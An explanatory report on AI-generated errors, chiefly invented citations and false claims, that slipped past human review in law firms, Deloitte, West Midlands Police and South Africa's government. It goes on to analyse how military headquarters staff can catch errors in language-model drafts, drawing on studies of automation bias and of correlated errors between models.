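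The main failure was that nobody was assigned to check the citations, and deference explains why nobody noticed this. The K&L Gates associate had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. He looked up the cases he found himself, so he knew how to check a citation and had the tools to do it, but he did not look up the ones a senior colleague had sent him.

The special master found the first errors because the brief had partly persuaded him and he wanted to read the cases it cited. He looked up several of them on Westlaw, a legal database. One real decision did not contain the long quotation attributed to it, and he could not find another case at all. He emailed the lawyers about both.

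About two hours later they filed a new version that replaced those two citations but still contained about half a dozen other errors. One of the replacements also gave the wrong page. The K&L Gates partner had assumed that the problem was probably limited to the two citations and had come from trouble formatting and uploading the file.

The special master then ordered one of the two partners to review every citation personally. Both partners and the associate did so, and within three days they submitted lists with the same ten entries. The three checks were not independent. The Ellis George partner had compared his findings with his colleagues', and all three gave page 477 for a passage that the special master had found on page 483. Still, they found the errors quickly once a review was required, so difficulty does not explain why the errors had survived.

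### Reviews that took place and still missed errors

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to CFO Dive.

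Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to Australia's Department of Finance. After finishing the analysis, the team used ChatGPT and an in-house tool built on OpenAI's models for two "publishing related tasks". One was to shorten an existing summary of a court case, and the other was to complete and format the citations from the team's own source list and a style guide. Everyone on the team had been trained to check AI output against the source material. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

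Asking a model to complete citations is risky because it may invent plausible details to fill gaps. A reviewer may also take the neat formatting as a sign that someone has already checked the source. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI for analysis of computer code, but Deloitte describes no similar agreement about the citations, so the department may have had no particular reason to check them.

It is unclear how thorough Deloitte's own review was. In the September letter, the firm described a review that followed its training and policies, but in an apology to DEWR the next month, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Perhaps one stage of review took place and another did not. We can't tell from these accounts whether the reviewers made too little effort, relied on one another, or checked the citations against something that was itself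 wrong.

Emails released by DEWR show that the department learned of the errors from a journalist, whom a welfare academic had contacted. The academic was probably Christopher Rudge, since Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) credits him with identifying the errors as hallucinations. Subject knowledge may have mattered more here than diligence. Some of the invented works were attributed to real scholars, and a reader who knows those scholars' field might notice an unfamiliar book without looking anything up.

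The same problem occurred in April 2026 at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm with stricter rules. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reprints the firm's apology to a bankruptcy court for a motion with invented citations. Before the firm's lawyers can use AI, they must complete two training modules, in which they are taught to "trust nothing and verify everything". Lawyers working on the motion broke the AI policy, and the firm's separate review of legal citations then missed the errors.

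That review also missed errors that appear to have been at least partly human. This suggests that the review was weak and that the AI errors weren't unusually hard to spot. The firm did not say whether its reviewers had opened the cited cases. The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, which had a reason to look for faults, found the invented citations.

### A football match that never took place

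On October 16, 2025, a public safety group in Birmingham, England, advised the football club Aston Villa to admit no visiting fans to its match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, as West Midlands Police had recommended. Eight days later, the police gave the group a written report explaining their recommendation, which referred to a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the head of the police inspectorate, reports that an interviewee from the force traced the error to a search with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

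The commander planning the police operation prepared the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. Unlike the two law firms, the force had a dedicated intelligence structure, with people whose job was to check such claims. But some of the material never passed through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Cooke concluded that the force had therefore not properly validated all of its material.

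The senior officers were also wrong about where the claim came from. In a letter to MPs quoted in The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police apologise for using AI in dodgy dossier*, the chief constable wrote that they had understood the match came from a Google search. The chief constable had earlier told Parliament that the force did not use AI. But a claim found through Google also needs checking, and a list of Maccabi's past matches would have shown that this one was false.

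The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) traces some of the force's key claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam to a Copilot query as well. Senior officers repeated these false claims to the safety group and MPs. The committee and Cooke both found that confirmation bias influenced the force's assessment. Officers who already saw the fans as unusually dangerous had little reason to question claims that fitted this view, so a second officer who shared it would have been a poor safeguard. Cooke also thought the force had presented its case so emphatically that the safety group had little choice but to accept it.

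Whether the invented match influenced the ban is less certain. The police did not mention it in their spoken briefings before the group's decision, although Cooke thinks the commanders already had the inaccurate material in mind when they made their recommendation. The group did intend to rely on the written report when it reconsidered the ban on October 24.

The Sunday Times exposed other problems when it obtained the report and put some of its claims about Amsterdam to the Dutch police, who did not recognise them. West Midlands officers had spoken to the same Dutch police before writing the report, but they had not recorded the meeting, and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. Anyone in the force checking the claims against that conversation would have had only the email and people's memories.

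A long chain of approval can also give false reassurance when none of the approvers would normally check a document's sources. South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy before the government published it on April 10, 2026 (Nozulela, *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*, 2026). At least 10% of its academic references were fictitious (DLA Piper, *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy*, 2026). Ministers decide whether they agree with a policy, and nobody would expect them to look up its references. The department that produced the draft should have checked them, but journalists at News24 found the problem (ITWeb, 2026).

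### Why these cases give no error rate

When a reviewer catches an invented citation, the author usually deletes it and nobody outside the organisation hears about it. Errors that nobody has noticed are also missing from the record. For every ten public failures, reviewers could have caught ten other errors or ten thousand. Aviation accident records also leave out errors that were caught or never noticed.

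An outsider found the errors in every case here, but for the same reason we can't conclude that outsiders are better at finding them. Errors found by insiders rarely become public. The outsiders' methods are more informative. The special master opened the cited cases and the Sunday Times asked the Dutch police, rather than relying on whether the text looked plausible.

Reviewers may also catch more errors when they have a motive to look for them. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that Boies Schiller, which caught Sullivan & Cromwell's errors, had failed to catch AI errors in a filing by its co-counsel in another case. Lawyers read an opponent's brief more sceptically than an ally's. But these are only two filings, and one may have contained more obvious errors than the other.

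The accounts also need some caution because many come from people defending their own conduct. The special master in Lacey accepted the lawyers' sworn statements, which agree on most details, but the chief constable's statements to Parliament turned out to be wrong. An organisation would learn more about how well its own reviewers perform by recording the false citations they catch before publication and any that readers find later.

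### Sanctions and corrections

The special master in Lacey refused to consider the plaintiff's briefs on the issue and denied her request for the documents. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, including $26,100 for his fees and $5,000 towards the insurer's legal costs. He called the affair a "collective debacle" but did not penalise any lawyer individually. He intended the sanctions to deter other lawyers and did not prescribe a new procedure for checking citations.

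Penalties and embarrassment do not always keep lawyers from repeating AI errors. Boies Schiller had already had to admit to AI errors in one of its own filings before it missed those of its co-counsel. The National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who kept submitting false citations until a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case. Sanctions may still be useful, because we don't know how many lawyers started checking their citations after reading about them.

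Sullivan & Cromwell rechecked all its filings in the affected case and found no other AI errors, but did find some minor mistakes that it attributed to people. The firm said it was considering changes to its training and review. In Birmingham, the chief constable stepped down, according to Sky Sports (*Political pressure may have influenced decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). In September 2026 the inspectorate called for a government review of public safety arrangements at events (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether either response will improve how people check AI-generated claims.

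Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of its A$440,000 fee, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). It also reviewed the report again and issued a corrected version dated September 26, 2025. In its accompanying *Statement of Assurance* (2025), the firm said that similar corrections to the statement did not affect the statement's findings or recommendations. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page records that the department replaced the corrected report on February 3, 2026, to make further corrections. The department did not specify whether these errors also came from AI, but a review done under public scrutiny had still left mistakes in the report.

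## Staff review of language-model products in a military headquarters

In a military headquarters, specialists handle the evidence and senior officers approve the finished document, much as West Midlands Police was supposed to do with its report. No published study appears to have measured how often two reviewers on a military staff catch errors that one would miss, so any estimate has to rely on experiments in which doctors and other people judged a model's output.

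### From sources to an approved product

Two common staff products are the intelligence summary, which describes what an enemy is doing and may do next, and the course of action, a possible plan for a mission. Analysts in the intelligence section usually draft the summary from reports by units, sensors and other agencies. A senior analyst edits it, and the head of the section releases it. More of the staff works on a course of action. Planners sketch it, sections such as logistics and communications check the parts that concern them, and the commander chooses among the options after a briefing. The US Army calls this the military decision-making process. A handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned describes how staff members track information in their own areas, assess how it affects each course of action, and use it in their recommendations.

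Reviewers later in this chain are less likely to see the evidence behind the product. The analysts and their supervisor can normally open the underlying reports. Planners and logisticians work mainly from the finished summary, although they have their own sources on matters such as fuel stocks. The commander and the chief of staff, who coordinates the sections, usually see the draft or a briefing based on it. They can ask for the sources but may not have time to read them. Security rules also prevent some reviewers from seeing some reports. Practice varies between headquarters.

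When five people have signed a draft, only one or two of them may therefore have been able to compare it easily with its sources. The others can judge whether the draft is clear, consistent and feasible, but they may have no way to tell if it puts an enemy unit in the wrong place when that place is plausible.

### Where language models enter

In December 2025 the US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, launched a platform called GenAI.mil. Arroyo (2025) describes a memorandum in which the defense secretary urged staff to make it part of their daily work, including for research and writing documents. At launch, it used Google's Gemini and could handle controlled unclassified information, a sensitive category that includes many staff papers but not classified intelligence summaries. The Department of War reported that more than 1.6 million people used the platform in its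 first six months, and that they had cut many tasks from months to days.

AI is also entering operational planning. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning" among the functions of Maven, a US military system for targeting and managing operations. In June 2026 the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Commanders remain in charge of every decision, but the announcement doesn't mention any staff review before the options reach them.

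The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports that staff use GenAI.mil to draft reports to Congress. The article describes this as fairly low-risk because a human reviewer can catch a misquoted statistic. It adds that the Pentagon has not disclosed any error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many errors there are to catch.

An analyst who writes a summary has to read the reports it is based on. If a model writes the summary, the analyst becomes its first reviewer and may approve it without reading those reports. Faster drafting also leaves less time to check each product unless the headquarters adds reviewers or produces fewer documents.

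Review is also harder when an agent chooses its own sources, a problem Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. Opening every report the agent cites lets a reviewer catch a misquotation, but it doesn't reveal an important report that the agent never retrieved. Richard and colleagues warn that an operator's presence does not guarantee human oversight. They leave how well people can supervise these agents to future research, because studying it requires experiments with people.

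### How well people catch a model's errors

Training in AI does not fully protect people against a model's mistakes. The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

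These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the adjusted loss on those cases was about 28 points. Some of that gap exists because correct advice helped the other group. Nobody worked without advice, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none. Sánchez adds that everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

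A model's explanation can make its errors more convincing. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 14.6 percentage points when it was a prediction with a confidence score, and by 21.1 points when a language model also explained it. Correct advice raised accuracy by 8.6 points without the explanation and by 13.4 points with it.

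In a second experiment, wrong advice barely affected the 153 primary care physicians. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise. But the physicians had to name the disease, and without help their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice could hardly lower that figure, so the result is weak evidence that experts can resist it. Still, medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did on the same task, which gives the expertise explanation some support.

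Reviewers also miss many errors when checking is their whole task. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a model's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of these errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when each correction took extra effort. In a headquarters, correcting one sentence may also mean changing a map and briefing slides. The effect of deadlines is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent among people reading pathology images, but seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The experiment produced too few cases of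 automation bias to settle the question.

All these experiments tested individuals. No published experiment appears to have compared groups with individuals when a language model gives wrong advice.

### When the second reviewer also asks a model

A second reviewer may well use a language model to check the draft. By September 2026, GenAI.mil offered versions of ChatGPT and Grok alongside Gemini, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (2026). A reviewer could check a Gemini draft with a model from another company, but this helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

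Different models often fail on the same questions. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems and found correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.65 between their results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of nine models was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one.

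*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The 0.77 figure also reflects the size and direction of each error, so it can't be used directly in the formula for joint misses.

A second model is also less useful as a check when it gives the same wrong answer as the first, because two different wrong answers would at least alert the reviewer to a problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

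Suppose two models are each wrong about 10% of claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The second model will be wrong about 55% of the claims that the first got wrong. If both give the same wrong answer in 60% of these shared failures, the second will confirm a third of the first model's errors. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers were chosen at random, it would confirm about 3%.

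Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. However, for 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A reviewer could therefore learn more by checking the source wherever the models disagree than by counting their votes.

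Checking a draft is a different task from answering multiple-choice questions, and models may do better when they have the sources. But models reviewing other AI-generated work in *Cross-Context Review* (2026) caught at most half of its factual errors and 18% of errors that depended on context. Starting a new session for the review did not clearly help. Newer models will probably catch more, although Kim and colleagues' findings suggest the errors they still miss may be more alike.

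### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a headquarters plants 100 errors in draft intelligence summaries to test its reviewers. The first reviewer checks each draft for plausibility and misses 60 errors, slightly more than the 56% that the *EduPanel* experts missed. The second reviewer has similar training, reads the same draft, and also misses 60%. Because the same statements look plausible to both, their misses have a correlation of 0.6. By the earlier formula, the share of errors that both miss is

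0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × √(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.50

The second reviewer has caught only about 10 of the 60 errors that the first missed.

Now suppose that the second reviewer instead starts with the source reports, writes down an answer to the summary's main questions, and only then reads the draft. This reviewer misses 40%, and the correlation falls to 0.1. Both reviewers now miss 26% of the errors, so the second has caught about 34 of the first reviewer's 60 misses. The table also shows what would happen if only one of the two figures improved:

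| Second reviewer | Misses alone | Correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the same draft | 60% | 0.6 | 50% |
| Reads the same draft but checks better | 40% | 0.6 | 38% |
| Uses the sources but checks no better | 60% | 0.1 | 38% |
| Uses the sources and checks better | 40% | 0.1 | 26% |

With these figures, half of the improvement comes from better checking and half from lower correlation. A more skilled reviewer who sees only the draft would therefore help as much as an ordinary reviewer who judges it on a different basis.

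Headquarters staff may not have time to check everything this way. If the second reviewer checks only the most important claims against the sources, and those claims contain a third of the errors, 42% of all errors still get past both reviewers, but only 26% of the errors in the most important claims do.

### What ordinary staff review can catch

The example assumes two similar reviewers, but a staff includes people with different expertise. A logistician may notice that a plan needs more fuel than the brigade can carry, and an engineer may know that a bridge cannot support tanks. These reviewers see only the draft, not the intelligence reports, but their own knowledge may make it easy to spot errors that an analyst would find hard to catch. Their misses could therefore be nearly uncorrelated with the analyst's, or even negatively correlated, without any change to the procedure.

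Sending a draft to several specialists works only if they share what they alone know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three chose a job candidate in an online chat, and each member had some information the others lacked. Only 32.6% of the groups without help agreed on the best candidate, compared with 56.5% of those in which a language model prompted the discussion, although the model was not given the right answer. The participants weren't a trained staff, and nobody gave them wrong advice. Still, the low rate without help suggests that circulating a draft isn't enough to combine the specialists' knowledge.

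Besides catching false statements, ordinary review lets sections discover that they are planning to use the same road, and it gives the people who must carry out a plan a chance to object. A commander may reasonably accept a few minor errors to decide sooner. But specialists are unlikely to catch an error outside their fields, such as an invented report about an enemy unit, unless someone checks the sources.

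### Changes to the review and their costs

The second reviewer could answer before seeing the draft, as in the example, but trials of this approach with AI advice have had weaker results than the example might suggest. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians a diagnostic system based on GPT-4. Physicians who saw its analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% afterward. The difference between the two final scores could easily be due to chance. Answering first took about a minute longer on cases that lasted roughly 11 minutes, although that difference could also be due to chance.

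Xu and colleagues also found that seeing the AI's advice first made no difference to final accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university summary of the research, claims that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. The evidence is that people who saw the advice first were more often classed as deferring to it. But that label applied to anyone who was right only when the AI was right, which on such a hard task would include many doctors who didn't know the answer.

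These trials may understate how much answering first would help in a headquarters. Everett's team did not plant errors, and participants in both trials saw the full case whichever order they followed. A staff reviewer who normally sees only the draft would have to open the sources to answer first, and reading them could matter more than the order. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely on a model more, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers.

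Reviewers who answer first should not show the model their answer before asking for its opinion. In a sample of Everett's cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. A reviewer could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation.

Answering first can also make people less willing to change their minds. *Who Goes First?* (2022) describes an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists used an AI tool. Those who had to record an answer before seeing the tool's findings agreed with it less than those who saw the findings from the start, whether the tool was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the tool. A headquarters should therefore require reviewers to report every disagreement.

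One advantage is that a junior officer who answers first can't defer to a senior colleague's view. The main drawback is that the second reviewer has to repeat part of the analysis, so a busy staff could do this only for a few questions on which the commander's decision depends. Staff could also save time as Xu and colleagues suggest, by calling in a second person only when AI advice has substantially changed someone's initial judgement. But this would miss cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake from the start.

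Prompts in the software would take less time, but there is little evidence that they help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts on people checking plans written by a model. Those asked to examine the plan's assumptions missed the fewest errors and those asked what-if questions missed the most, but neither group differed significantly from people who received no prompts.

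Making a named person responsible for checking each important claim against its source would probably take less work than a second analysis. It would address the failure in the Lacey case, where each lawyer assumed that someone else had checked the citations. The reviewer should sign and record which source they opened. No trial appears to have tested this in staff work, and imposing accountability made no clear difference to lone airline pilots. Dividing the claims among reviewers gives each claim only one checker, so the most important claims may need two. A senior officer who has no time to open the source is a poor choice of reviewer.

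A headquarters could plant errors in products to give reviewers individual feedback. In the Berlin experiments, people loafed less when they expected such feedback. It is safest to plant the errors in training exercises or old products, since one left in a live intelligence summary could reach the commander. Real mistakes from earlier model drafts would make good test material, because obvious invented errors would make the reviewers look better than they are. Senior officers may dislike having their misses counted, so it might help to give each person their results privately.

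The same method could test whether a new arrangement works. A headquarters would need about 65 planted errors under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the example (50% versus 26%), or more if the errors in each document resemble one another. Writing and tracking that many would take weeks of work, but a large headquarters could spread this over several exercises.

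None of these measures helps if a junior reviewer finds an error but stays silent or is overruled. In the example, if rank pressure blocks half of the second reviewer's additional catches, 43% of errors get through instead of 26%. First officers' lower correction rate in airline cockpits suggests that this concern is realistic. A headquarters could let any reviewer attach a written objection that stays with the product until it reaches the commander. For important claims, it could also let the reviewer hold the product until someone opens the source.

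Senior officers have reason to be impatient with objections. If a draft contains 40 claims, two of them wrong, a reviewer who performs like the *EduPanel* experts will on average raise about four false alarms for each error caught. A chief of staff who sees this pattern may start dismissing objections and could reject many correct ones, as the arbitration panels did in breast screening. Requiring each objection to name the claim and the conflicting source would make it quicker to settle.

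Staff can protect a reviewer's dissent without always accepting it. Kahn and colleagues describe the US Army's Patriot missile system as biased towards trusting the automation, and the Navy's AEGIS system as biased towards human judgement. They discuss an AEGIS case in which bias against the automation caused harm. When a reviewer and a model disagree, the staff should, where possible, check the evidence before deciding which to believe. If the deadline prevents this, the commander should at least know that the claim is disputed.
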